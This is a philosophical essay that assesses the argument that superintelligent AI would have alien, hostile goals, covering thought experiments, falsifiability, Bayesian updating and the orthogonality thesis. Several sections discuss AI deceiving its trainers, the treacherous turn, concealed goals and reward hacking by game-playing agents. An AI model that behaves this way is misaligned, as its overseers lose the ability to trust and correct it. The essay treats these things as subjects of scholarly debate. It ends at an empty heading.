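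Critics have also accused the argument's authors of neglecting existing scholarship. The charge is weak against Bostrom, whose 2012 paper discusses Hume and Parfit and credits Omohundro. It is weaker still against Carlsmith, who names half a dozen critics whose objections he tried to take into account. His employer also paid for more criticism. MIRI answered Davis point by point. The charge fits the 2025 book better. MacAskill had hoped for a serious response to criticism of the authors' older arguments, and did not find one. Collier notes that the book's chapter on why an AI would kill people answers five counterarguments, for instance that humans might be useful trading partners or good pets, and that critics had already made all five by 2008. The printed book covers few of the objections that Carlsmith's reviewers raised in 2021. The online supplement goes considerably further, and Kraus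 draws on it repeatedly for the authors' replies.

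## What can thought experiments show about the goals of AI?

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so people who argue about what one would want often begin with thought experiments, which are imagined cases used to draw conclusions about the real world. Some critics take the many thought experiments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a sign that its authors lack evidence. But physicists have reasoned this way since Galileo, so critics need a stronger objection than that the cases are imaginary.

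One coherent imagined case is enough to show that something is possible. A story can also make readers notice an assumption they did not know they were making. Predicting what will happen also requires reasons to think that the real world will resemble the story. Defenders of the argument use imagined minds for all three purposes, sometimes on a single page.

### Paperclips, nests and Mink

Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, as one of two examples of how artificial minds need not have human motives. People rarely make willing slaves, he wrote, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no wish to rebel. It could also care only about making as many paperclips as possible, and resist anyone who tried to change that. Bostrom used the paperclip example as a warning later in the paper. If well-meaning programmers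 made a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, it might convert first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

His 2014 book used the example to show why simple precautions might fail. Suppose the makers ask for exactly a million paperclips. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it might go on using resources to check.

In popular retellings of the paperclip thought experiment, a careless factory owner asks an AI for paperclips and gets too many, which is a failure of outer alignment. Yudkowsky has complained that this misses his intended lesson. His version describes a failure of inner alignment, in which the makers ask for something else entirely and the machine still ends up with the goal of making tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips.

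The story of aliens who prize prime numbers of stones in their nests also has a precursor, Yudkowsky's 2008 parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*. It describes a species with a passion for sorting pebbles. They can't explain what makes a heap correct, but they agree that nothing matters more. Some of them are sure that a machine smarter than they are would build only correct heaps. Readers can see that this is silly, and may then notice that they had similarly expected a brilliant AI to become kind. The parable is effective at exposing this hidden assumption.

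The nest story goes further, because Yudkowsky and Soares follow it with a prediction about AI. *IABIED misc discussion thread*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage, which comes straight after the story in their book. In it, they say that most alien species probably would not fill their homes with a large prime number of stones, and that this is as easy to predict as a lottery ticket losing. Similarly, they say, most powerful AIs made by anything like current methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people.

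Mink is a chatbot that a fictional company called Galvanic trains to keep its users engaged. Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten summarises the book's four increasingly strange versions of what Mink does once it becomes superintelligent.

| Version | What Mink turns out to want |
|---|---|
| No complications | Delighted human chat partners, whom it keeps in cages |
| One minor complication | Artificial chat partners, so it kills the humans |
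| One modest complication | Strings of nonsense text that excite it more than real conversation does |
| One big complication | Angry chat partners in place of happy ones |

Yudkowsky and Soares call the simplest version a toy and expect a real AI to involve many complications at once. They are not predicting cages or nonsense text. According to Alexander, they want to show that a sensible person estimating how far goals could drift from a training target would never have guessed a result as odd as the one evolution produced in humans. The Mink example is aimed at readers who assume that an AI trained to please people would, at worst, want to please them too much.

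### Are thought experiments just arguments?

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument with picturesque details added. Anyone can rewrite it as premises and a conclusion, and the conclusion deserves only as much trust as the rewritten argument gives it. Galileo's case against Aristotle is the standard example. If heavy stones fall faster than light ones, then a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down. But the two together weigh more than the heavy stone alone, so they should also fall faster. This shows, without a physical experiment, that Aristotle's rule leads to a contradiction.

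Tamar Gendler, a philosopher now at Yale, replied in 1998 that the rewriting loses something. A determined Aristotelian could avoid the written argument's conclusion, for example by insisting that two stones on a string are neither quite one object nor quite two. This objection looks ridiculous once you picture the stones. Gendler argues that people know a great deal about how objects behave that they have never put into words, and that imagining a particular case lets them use this knowledge.

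Daniel Dennett was more suspicious of thought experiments. In his 1980 reply to Searle's Chinese Room, he coined the term "intuition pump" for a story that produces a gut reaction its audience then mistakes for a conclusion. He did not think all such stories were bad, and he made up plenty himself. He advised turning the knobs, which means changing details that shouldn't matter to see whether the reaction stays the same.

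Gendler's defence is strongest when the people imagining a scenario have relevant experience, as everyone has with dropping things. Nobody has dealt with a superintelligence, so readers of a story about one draw on what they know about people, animals and film characters. That knowledge is enough for the story of the pebble sorters, who make the familiar mistake of assuming that others share their tastes, but it helps little with how gradient descent shapes a network's goals. If anyone has unspoken knowledge about that, it is the researchers who train the models, and they disagree with each other.

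Much of the nest story's force also comes from choosing a value that does nothing for anyone. If the birds cared about dry nests instead of prime numbers, another species might well share that value, since damp is bad for many kinds of young. Some human values also seem to have no use, but others, such as keeping promises, help almost any group of creatures to live together. Defenders answer that another species would want dryness for its own nests and not for the birds', so sharing a type of value with others does not mean caring about them.

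Changing how the newcomers learned matters more. Suppose they had learned to speak, plan and argue by reading everything the birds ever wrote. They might have picked up the birds' feeling about nests, or they might only be able to talk about it convincingly. The comparison with a lottery ticket no longer seems natural, and the story doesn't help us decide between the two possibilities. Language models, which learn from human writing, are in the same position as these newcomers.

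### The nest story as premises and a conclusion

Norton's test makes it possible to say where the story stops working. Its first part could be written like this.

1. The birds' feeling about prime numbers came from accidents in their evolution.
2. Intelligence can arise without those accidents.
3. So an intelligent species could lack the feeling.
4. Human values also depend on accidents in our history.
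5. So an intelligent AI could lack human values.

This is a respectable argument. Someone who thinks that any sufficiently rational mind would discover moral truths and follow them will reject all or part of premise 4. Everyone else should probably accept the conclusion, which is only that an AI *could* lack human values. The book's prediction that advanced AI would have alien goals needs further argument.

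6. Goals that leave people free and happy are a tiny share of the goals an AI could have.
7. Training does not favour those goals strongly enough to make up for their small share.
8. So an AI will probably lack them.

Premise 7 carries most of the weight, and nothing in a story about birds bears on it. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Say that there are *N* possible goals, that *k* of them are good for people, and that training makes each good goal *w* times as likely as each of the others. The probability of a good goal is then

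*P* = *wk* / (*wk* + *N* − *k*)

Suppose one possible goal in a million is good, and training is *w* times as likely to produce it as any other single goal. The chance of getting the good goal is one in a million if *w* is 1, 50% if *w* is a million, and 99% if *w* is a hundred million. These numbers are invented, and real goals don't come in a neat list. But you can infer very little from the number of possible goals without knowing something about *w*, and developers put a great deal of effort into making *w* large.

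For the birds and their neighbours, *w* = 1 is a fair guess, because the two species evolved separately and nothing pushed the other one towards prime numbers. The person who started the LessWrong thread points out that the same reasoning applied to AI proves too much. Narrow targets are easier to miss than wide ones, so the counting is a reason to worry, but it can't show that people aiming at one will miss. One commenter calls the mistake a "random potshot" fallacy, because it treats building an AI as a blind shot into the space of possible minds.

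That objection succeeds against the passage taken on its own, but it is less damaging to the book, because Yudkowsky and Soares spend the previous chapter arguing for something like premise 7, mostly by comparing training to evolution. The nest story can illustrate the conclusion of that argument, but it can't support the conclusion if the comparison fails.

The Mink story does a little better on the same test because it describes a way for the wrong goal to arise, which the nest story doesn't. The argument is that training rewards engagement, several different desires would all have earned the reward, and the scores don't show which one the AI has, so Mink could end up with any of them. This leaves open how often that would happen, and the only explanation for the version with angry chat partners is that evolution gave peacocks enormous tails.

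A defender who writes as S.K. restates the whole book as plain claims, chapter by chapter. S.K. reduces Chapter 4 to the claim that an AI's goals correlate at best with what training reinforced, not with what its makers were trying to instil, and Chapter 5 to the claim that those goals are hard to predict and would not go along with human flourishing. S.K. calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk, and the summary shows that the argument can be made without the stories. It also makes it easier to see that the argument is weak where it relies on the lottery comparison to connect two separate claims, "hard to predict" and "would not go along with human flourishing".

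Simplified cases can teach us something even though they leave things out, as frictionless surfaces do in physics classes. Barrett and colleagues ask which of the book's simplifications are "felicitous falsehoods", philosophers' term for statements that are not strictly true but are true enough to reason with. They include the claim that nobody can inspect or list all the goals of an AI built with current techniques. The tools for doing so do not exist, and Barrett and colleagues think that testing behaviour would be inadequate. They add that applying the claim to future systems with high confidence probably requires more theory.

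### Can imagined cases help with forecasting?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, argued in a series of essays in 2022 that engineers should take thought experiments more seriously. He thought that extending the trends in existing systems was a good start for forecasting AI, but that it goes wrong when more of the same thing produces something new. Uranium, for example, starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. Larger language models had already surprised people by learning new tasks from a few examples, an ability that nobody had designed and that smaller models barely had.

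Steinhardt therefore recommended using several reference points, which he called anchors. One is existing AI systems. Another is humans, since machines will presumably acquire human abilities they still lack, such as long-term planning, but this comparison can lead people to treat machines as human. Thought experiments about a very capable optimiser help correct for that by having people consider what a system would do merely because it served its goal. Steinhardt did not want thought experiments to replace evidence, and elsewhere in the series he argued that findings about existing systems generalise surprisingly far.

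One of his examples was an AI that wants something other than what its training rewards, understands that it is in training, and behaves well for as long as that serves its goals. In 2022 this was close to pure speculation. Barrett and colleagues now consider it an empirical finding that AI systems have situational awareness, meaning they know something about what they are and what is happening to them. They cite theoretical support for the further claim that a misaligned AI would conceal its goals when revealing them would put it at a disadvantage. So part of the thought experiment has turned out to be true of real systems, though it took empirical research to establish this.

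Steinhardt was much more sceptical of stories. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* he says they are a great way to communicate a risk but a bad way to predict the future, because most are too specific to be probable and they tend to have short, simple chains of cause and effect. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. Steinhardt's objections apply less to the paperclip maximiser, a fairly good thought experiment with almost no plot, than to the versions of Mink, which are all stories.

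History contains no superintelligences, so relying on it to judge their risks is a problem. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". An analyst can't assign a probability to a catastrophe that nobody has thought of, so the paper proposes inventing and refining scenarios systematically before estimating how likely each one is. This is a modest and sensible use for stories. Alien goals belong among the scenarios to estimate, but describing them vividly doesn't make them more likely.

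The philosopher John Danaher worried about how taking such a scenario seriously would affect our use of evidence. In a 2015 article in *Minds and Machines*, he compared Bostrom with sceptical theists. These religious philosophers respond to the problem of evil by saying that human minds are too limited to judge whether any particular suffering is pointless, because God may have reasons we can't see. Critics reply that this doubt is hard to limit to the problem of evil. If hidden reasons might justify anything, it is unclear why anyone should step in to prevent a terrible crime.

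Danaher found a similar move in what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", when an AI that behaved well because it was weak becomes strong enough to attack. If that is a real possibility, any amount of good behaviour in tests is compatible with hostile goals. Danaher thought this might be a *reductio*, showing that something is wrong with a view on which no test could ever reassure us. Or it might be one more reason to worry, because a technology that nobody can test is frightening to build. He concluded that people in the debate need to decide how much a mere possibility should count.

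The comparison is good, but AI researchers have options that theologians lack. They can copy an AI, run it thousands of times, look inside it, and study weaker versions that may be worse at hiding things. In the treacherous turn, the AI also has a reason to deceive, since an AI with bad goals would do better by concealing them.

The effect of such a scenario on the evidence is also limited, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

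odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose an AI with good goals always passes a test, and one with hidden bad goals passes it 90% of the time. The ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so someone who thought good goals 50% likely should move to about 53% when the AI passes. The pessimist is right that this is little reassurance. But the possibility of deception only weakens the evidence for good goals, and can't by itself raise anyone's confidence in disaster from 50% to 95%.

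### The charge that the argument is untestable

Ten years later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raised a much harsher version of Danaher's worry. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of having a theory that no observation could refute. The three run Mechanize, a company that builds AI to automate work, and they open by noting that their critics think this will destroy the world. They would lose a great deal if governments adopted the policies in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent their careers on the opposite view, so neither side is disinterested, but the charge still needs an answer.

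Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory with some evidence behind it. They agree that demanding an actual hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. But they consider a theory about deep learning unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences. They complain that the main chapter on misalignment has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about Mink, but practically no research on real AI.

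Barnett and colleagues also dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its makers trained it until it acted that way. They reply that one could reason like this about anybody. A co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence.

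The cookie example is partly right, but we know from experience that few people who bring cookies are murderers, and we have no comparable record for advanced AI. A closer comparison would be a stranger whose employer had coached him for months to seem generous. His cookies would be weaker evidence of good character, but they still wouldn't be evidence that he had poisoned them.

The most serious accusation, from Barnett and colleagues, is that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and that each time new evidence seemed to go against them, they maintained that their theory had always allowed for it. Collier also complained about selective use of evidence, but Barnett and colleagues go further and compare the method to theology. They write that the book develops elaborate theories about ultrapowerful beings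 that do not exist, supports them with long chains of abstract reasoning and allegory, and ends with a choice between salvation and extinction. They insist that they mean more than that the book is wrong. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, because it starts from something people observe.

The investor Marc Andreessen had made a cruder version of the charge, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) rewrites as premises and a conclusion. One premise is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Another is that arguments for existential risk contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough to be derailed by code bugs or blind rule-following. This is a contradiction only if a clever machine must share its makers' purposes, which the orthogonality thesis denies.

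Alexander has little patience with people who say humanity can't die out because it never has, and then panic about falling birth rates. He is more sympathetic to the instinct behind the objection, which is to ignore most possible catastrophes. This has often served people well. Fear of overpopulation, for example, led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and a more drastic response would have been worse. But the same instinct left countries unprepared for COVID. Alexander suggests that a convincing case for AI risk would explain why people should make an exception for it, and he isn't sure that the book does.

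### How well do the replies work?

Barnett and colleagues call the theory untestable, but they also present evidence against it, which would be impossible if it were untestable. They maintain that the theory would most naturally lead us to expect AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever catch them doing so. They add that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite looks human, which would count against alien goals. The fairest reading of their charge is that the theory in its plain form made predictions that failed, and that Yudkowsky and Soares protect it by keeping it vague.

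S.K. answers that no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. That is reasonable, but if nobody should expect today's systems to plot, whatever their goals are, then the lack of plots isn't evidence for either side.

Other defenders argue that falsifiability is symmetric, because two forecasts can be tested against each other only where they disagree about something observable. Suppose one group expects superintelligence to have alien goals and another expects it to be benign, but both expect today's weaker systems to be mostly helpful. Observing today's systems can't show which group is right, and if that makes the pessimistic forecast unscientific, the optimistic one is unscientific too. These defenders add that for years most people doubted general AI was coming at all, and that their forecast was testable against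 that view and did well. They complain that their opponents called the prediction of alien goals unfalsifiable only after accepting that general AI was coming.

The symmetry isn't perfect. No number of quiet years can refute a forecast of disaster that has no date, but one catastrophe would refute the people who deny it. Quiet years count slightly against the forecast only if it implied some chance of disaster in each of them and an AI that could have caused one existed at the time. The symmetry removes a reason to dismiss the defenders' forecast, but it gives no reason to believe it. If the observations so far fit both forecasts equally well, 95% confidence in one of them has to come entirely from theory.

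Defenders can't have it both ways about evidence, either. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is something that may or may not happen, the laws of probability require that

P(*H*) = P(*H* given *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* given not *E*) × P(not *E*)

Our confidence in a claim now is an average of what it would be if we saw a piece of evidence and what it would be if we didn't. So if seeing the evidence would raise our confidence, not seeing it must lower it. If a chatbot's attempt at blackmail supports the case for alien goals, then a long run of tests without blackmail must weaken that case, at least a little.

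Yudkowsky and Soares propose a test in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the book's website. They contrast an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose stranger drives merely coincide with helpfulness under typical conditions. Both would act helpfully most of the time, so the test is to see how each behaves in edge cases. This answers the claim that the theory has no consequences for existing systems, but it doesn't specify which edge cases count or how much bad behaviour the rival theory would allow. Barnett and colleagues, for instance, refuse to count an AI's odd reactions to inputs designed to confuse it.

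Earlier predictions can also be scored, and the results are mixed.

| Prediction | What happened | Does it favour alien goals over rival views? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will become extremely capable; a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could do a lot over the internet without a robot body | Largely borne out; AI agents now carry out long tasks on computers | No, since many optimists expected powerful AI too |
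| A small team will write a self-improving AI by hand | Wrong so far; large companies train neural networks | It counts against the older version of the argument |
| AI systems will exploit flaws in how people score them | Borne out | No, since researchers already knew this |
| AI drives will part from helpfulness in edge cases | AI systems do misbehave in some of them | Perhaps, but the two sides disagree about what the cases mean |

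A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues explains why predicting reward hacking earns Yudkowsky's institute little credit. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point and collected the reward on every lap. In 2004, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track learned to drive forwards and backwards along one straight piece of it. The 1998 paper came out before the institute existed, and a successful prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories would have predicted something else.

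Another commenter under the same essay rejects the demand for data altogether, arguing that if the nature of a future system logically implies a risk, it is silly to answer that nobody has observed it yet. This is the best of the replies, because science supports some forecasts about things that have never happened. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, less than one in a quintillion. The defenders' own example is Stockfish, a chess program that will almost certainly beat a human opponent even though the opponent can't predict its moves.

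But people have tested the mechanisms behind these examples. Physicists have measured half-lives many times, and Stockfish has a long record of beating people. Such mechanisms normally support intermediate predictions as well. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should appear in the sky next month. For AI goals, the relevant mechanism would be a theory of which goals training produces, and defenders of the argument themselves keep pointing out that nobody has one. Their slogan, "grown, not crafted", is a good reason to be uncertain about what an AI will want. It doesn't justify near-certainty unless good goals are as rare as winning lottery tickets, so the argument still depends on premise 7.

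Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to put numbers on this problem. A calculation of risk is worth only as much as the argument behind it, so the estimate should allow for the argument being wrong:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(it is sound) + P(disaster if it is not) × P(it is not)

Suppose the case for doom implies a 99% risk if it is sound, you are 70% sure it is, and you would put the risk at 10% otherwise. Your overall estimate should be about 72%. To reach the 90% that MIRI's leaders give, you would have to be about 90% sure of the argument. Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with reassuring estimates, and the formula changes those even more. Thorstad's total for Carlsmith's premises was 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is mistaken, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall figure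 rises to 0.05%, 2,500 times as high.

### Do unprecedented catastrophes have probabilities?

All these calculations assume that it makes sense to give such an event a probability. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts today's estimates with the work of John Graunt, who in 1662 used London's parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his sums, but no such records exist for estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky's estimate is roughly 95 to 100%, and that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is around 10 to 20%.

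The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that more data won't bring such estimates together. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same figure on the available evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid impact is canonical even without a recent example, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it. The essay argues that the chance of AI killing everyone is not canonical, because another year of AI progress without a catastrophe fits the optimists' theories as well as the pessimists'.

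In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. If two people put the risk at 90% and 5%, evidence with a ratio of 1.1 in favour of doom moves them to about 91% and 5.5%, which leaves them about as far apart as before.

The same new evidence sometimes pushes optimists and pessimists further apart. Suppose a new AI model discovers a large number of unknown security flaws in software. A pessimist might conclude that AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them. An optimist might expect the shock to prompt governments to act and make later systems safer.

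The essay raises a separate problem with the definition of existential catastrophe, which philosophers often define as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Estimating its probability by simulating possible futures requires a rule for deciding which futures count as catastrophes. No finite simulation can show that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover after the simulation stops. The author proves that any rule that gives an answer in finite time must misclassify some futures. This matters less for the claim in the book's title, because a finite simulation can show that everyone has died.

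One critic imagined intelligent aliens on a planet that no meteor had ever struck, who see a moon-sized rock heading towards them, and argued that they could surely work out that they were in trouble. The author agreed, but explained that the aliens would understand the physics of the collision, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. The critic also maintained that the world is full of relevant evidence, because arguments about AI risk involve algorithms, economics and politics, and facts about all of these can show that someone's model is wrong. The critic thought an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could settle the question. The author replied that unlimited thinking can't supply evidence that distinguishes between the theories if the evidence doesn't exist.

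The critic has the stronger argument about goals. The mathematics shows that if the evidence can't distinguish between two theories, people will keep roughly the beliefs they started with. But the proof has to assume that the evidence can't distinguish between them, which is an empirical question. An uneventful year may provide little evidence about extinction, but experiments on how training changes what a model does in new situations are directly relevant to premise 7. The essay's argument is much stronger against precise figures for the whole chain of events than against estimates for a single step.

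As a remedy, the author proposes that opponents agree in advance on observable events that would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power on its own initiative, and on which way each event should move their estimates. Yudkowsky and Soares had no such agreement with Barnett and colleagues. When both sides looked at the same six kinds of chatbot misbehaviour, Yudkowsky and Soares saw evidence of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues saw human ones.

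## Does intelligence constrain what an agent wants?

Counting possible goals is worthwhile only if a superintelligent machine could have most of them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that it could, with a few exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a tiny mind to hold. Bostrom also noted that an agent may not count as having a goal unless the goal shapes its decisions, which takes some processing power. These exceptions don't rule out dangerous goals, because a goal as simple as making paperclips takes very little memory.

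### A modest claim and a strong one

People use the thesis to make two claims. The modest one is that a superintelligence with terrible goals could exist. The strong one is that learning that a machine is superintelligent gives you no evidence about whether its goals are good. Bayes' rule shows how far apart these are:

odds of good goals in a superintelligence = odds of good goals in AIs generally × *L*

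*L* is the probability that an AI with good goals is superintelligent, divided by the same probability for an AI with bad goals. The strong claim is that *L* equals 1. The modest claim is only that *L* is finite, so that bad goals don't make superintelligence impossible. If training gives AIs in general a 10% chance of good goals, an *L* of 9 would raise that chance to 50% for superintelligent ones, and an *L* of 171 would raise it to 95%.

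The argument for alien goals requires a claim somewhere between the modest one and the strong one. Its defenders don't need the strong claim, because the argument would still hold if smarter machines tended to be slightly kinder. But the modest claim allows *L* to be enormous, so they need some reason to think *L* isn't.

The modest claim is useful on its own as a guard against complacency. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it this way, arguing that if most possible goals would lead an agent to do something dangerous, nobody should be extremely confident before releasing a new AI that it won't do the same. Even *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, which accuses advocates of sliding between the claims, accepts that Bostrom gave reasonable grounds for doubting that AI is bound to behave morally. It calls the modest claim a "motte", after the fortified mound to which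 medieval defenders retreated when they couldn't hold the surrounding land.

### Hume and Kant

If Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, two people could agree about every fact and still want opposite things without either having reasoned badly. Immanuel Kant thought that reason itself supplies some goals, so anyone who thought clearly enough about how to act would see that they must respect other people, whatever they wanted.

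The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that if Kant was right that rationality brings morality, and intelligence goes with rationality, an explosion of intelligence would also be an explosion of morality. Designers might not entirely welcome this, because a more intelligent successor could reject the values they had given it. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that reason doesn't determine values, but he isn't certain. He also noted that the optimistic conclusion could fail even if Kant was right, because a machine might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality.

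Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, names Christine Korsgaard as perhaps the best defender of the Kantian tradition, which holds that simply being an agent with a consistent policy for acting makes one ethical. Allan Gibbard objected that there could be a thoroughly consistent Caligula who set out to maximise suffering. If Gibbard is right, consistency alone doesn't lead to kindness, and a Kantian has to say what else reason contributes.

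### Would a superintelligence discover right and wrong?

Some people hope for a moral superintelligence without relying on Kant. They think a clever enough mind would discover moral facts, as it would discover facts of physics. Their argument needs five premises.

1. Some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them (moral realism).
2. A superintelligence would find out which acts these are.
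3. Anyone who judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. In a superintelligence, this motivation would prevail over every other desire.
5. Doing what is right would leave humanity alive and well.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination of the first four claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". A defender of orthogonality has to reject only one of them.

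Rejecting premise 1 or premise 3 is not a fringe position in philosophy. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% internalism. If the two opinions were independent, roughly 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. Many internalists also apply premise 3 only to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

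Premise 2 looks safer, since Bostrom himself wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. Defenders can still reply, as he later did, against premise 2 that a brilliant planner might never form moral beliefs, or against premise 4 that a stronger desire might outweigh them.

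Premise 5 is easy to overlook. Suppose the moral truth is that only pleasure matters. An obedient superintelligence would then rearrange matter to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram per second, and human brains are far from the best arrangement for that. Häggström recounts that Bostrom discussed this possibility in his 2014 book and suggested, as a compromise, that we keep the Milky Way and give up about a hundred billion other galaxies to pleasure.

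Dung's best objection grants internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments motivate, in its strongest form. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no pull to follow it. Internalists usually allow that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. A machine could therefore say that killing is wrong and still turn everyone into paperclips without being a counterexample to internalism.

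This puts premises 2 and 3 in conflict. If moral judgement includes being motivated, then intelligence alone doesn't guarantee moral judgement. If moral judgement doesn't include motivation, then judging correctly doesn't guarantee acting well. An opponent could insist that a superintelligence surpasses people at everything, including sincere moral judgement. The paperclip machine would then not count as a superintelligence, but it would be just as dangerous.

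Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk, but not to zero. That seems sensible, since the philosophical question is unsettled. He also describes a middle possibility, taken from Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI's goals might change as it reflects and then settle at one of a few stopping points. Designers would then have less freedom than orthogonality implies, and their task would be to start the AI close to a good stopping point.

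### Do smarter minds tend to be better?

Intelligence might go with better values on average, even if it doesn't guarantee them. In a summary of his paper for general readers, Dung repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception. But these people were all human, and learning may have strengthened sympathies they already had. The comparison can't show what learning would do for a machine that started without any.

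Dung also discusses a more general hypothesis from the philosopher Peter Railton, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally important features of a situation depend on each other. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

Dung replies, as MIRI did to Davis, that being good at moral reasoning is different from having moral goals. This is a convincing defence of the modest claim, but it is less convincing against Railton, who claims only that moral reasoning and moral goals would normally develop together.

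Dung thinks that to refute orthogonality, a critic would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to acquire particular abilities. He cites evidence against this from reinforcement learning, in which a program gets a numerical reward for what it does and adjusts itself to get more. Developers can train a system to be excellent at earning almost any reward, including one they have specified badly. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether the broad competence of a superintelligence could also come from such a wide variety of rewards. If only a few kinds of reward can produce it, ability would constrain goals.

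Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence might lead to kindness. Kindness might serve the machine's other goals, a kind disposition might endure as the machine grew smarter, or the machine might value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient, or unlikely without deliberate design. This leaves room for optimism about an AI whose makers design it to be kind.

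### Petersen's argument from complicated goals

Petersen makes the most ambitious case that superintelligence would tend to be ethical, and he tries to build it from premises Bostrom already accepts. He starts with how hard it is to write down even a silly goal. "Maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody is left to use. If only useful clips count, the machine is much less threatening. Nobody could settle all such questions in advance, so the AI will have to learn what its goal is.

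Petersen tries to explain how an agent could learn a final goal, given a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. If an AI changes its goal for a reason, that reason was its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. He answers that an agent can learn a final goal through coherence, by adjusting its beliefs and goals together until they fit. He thinks people do something like this when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to prefer warm company to money.

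Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In Street's version, Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment. Petersen argues that this is bad planning even by Bostrom's standards, since Bostrom expects good planners to protect their goals from change. This weakens Bostrom's use of Parfit's example, but it doesn't count against the paperclip maximiser, whose goal stays the same over time.

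Software can copy itself, so an AI would see no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. Petersen applies the same reasoning to the AI's makers. The AI descends from them, so it would treat their intentions as part of what it has to work out. It would also see no sharp line between its makers' goals and other people's, and would end up trying to reconcile everyone's. Petersen thinks that reconciling goals in this way is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

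Petersen's step from an AI's goals back to its makers' intentions looks weak. Children often know what their parents hoped for them and want something else. Similarly, an AI that knew its makers' intentions would let them guide its goals only if it already wanted to do what they intended. Petersen also treats learning a goal as a kind of reasoning, which is how ethics enters the argument. But gradient descent changes an AI's weights from outside, and could leave it with a complicated goal that it never reasoned about.

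Petersen admits that his argument gives no reassurance about an AI whose goal is simple enough to specify in advance. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30%. Anyone who accepts that figure can put the chance of alien goals no higher than about 70%, however poorly they think training instills the intended goals.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

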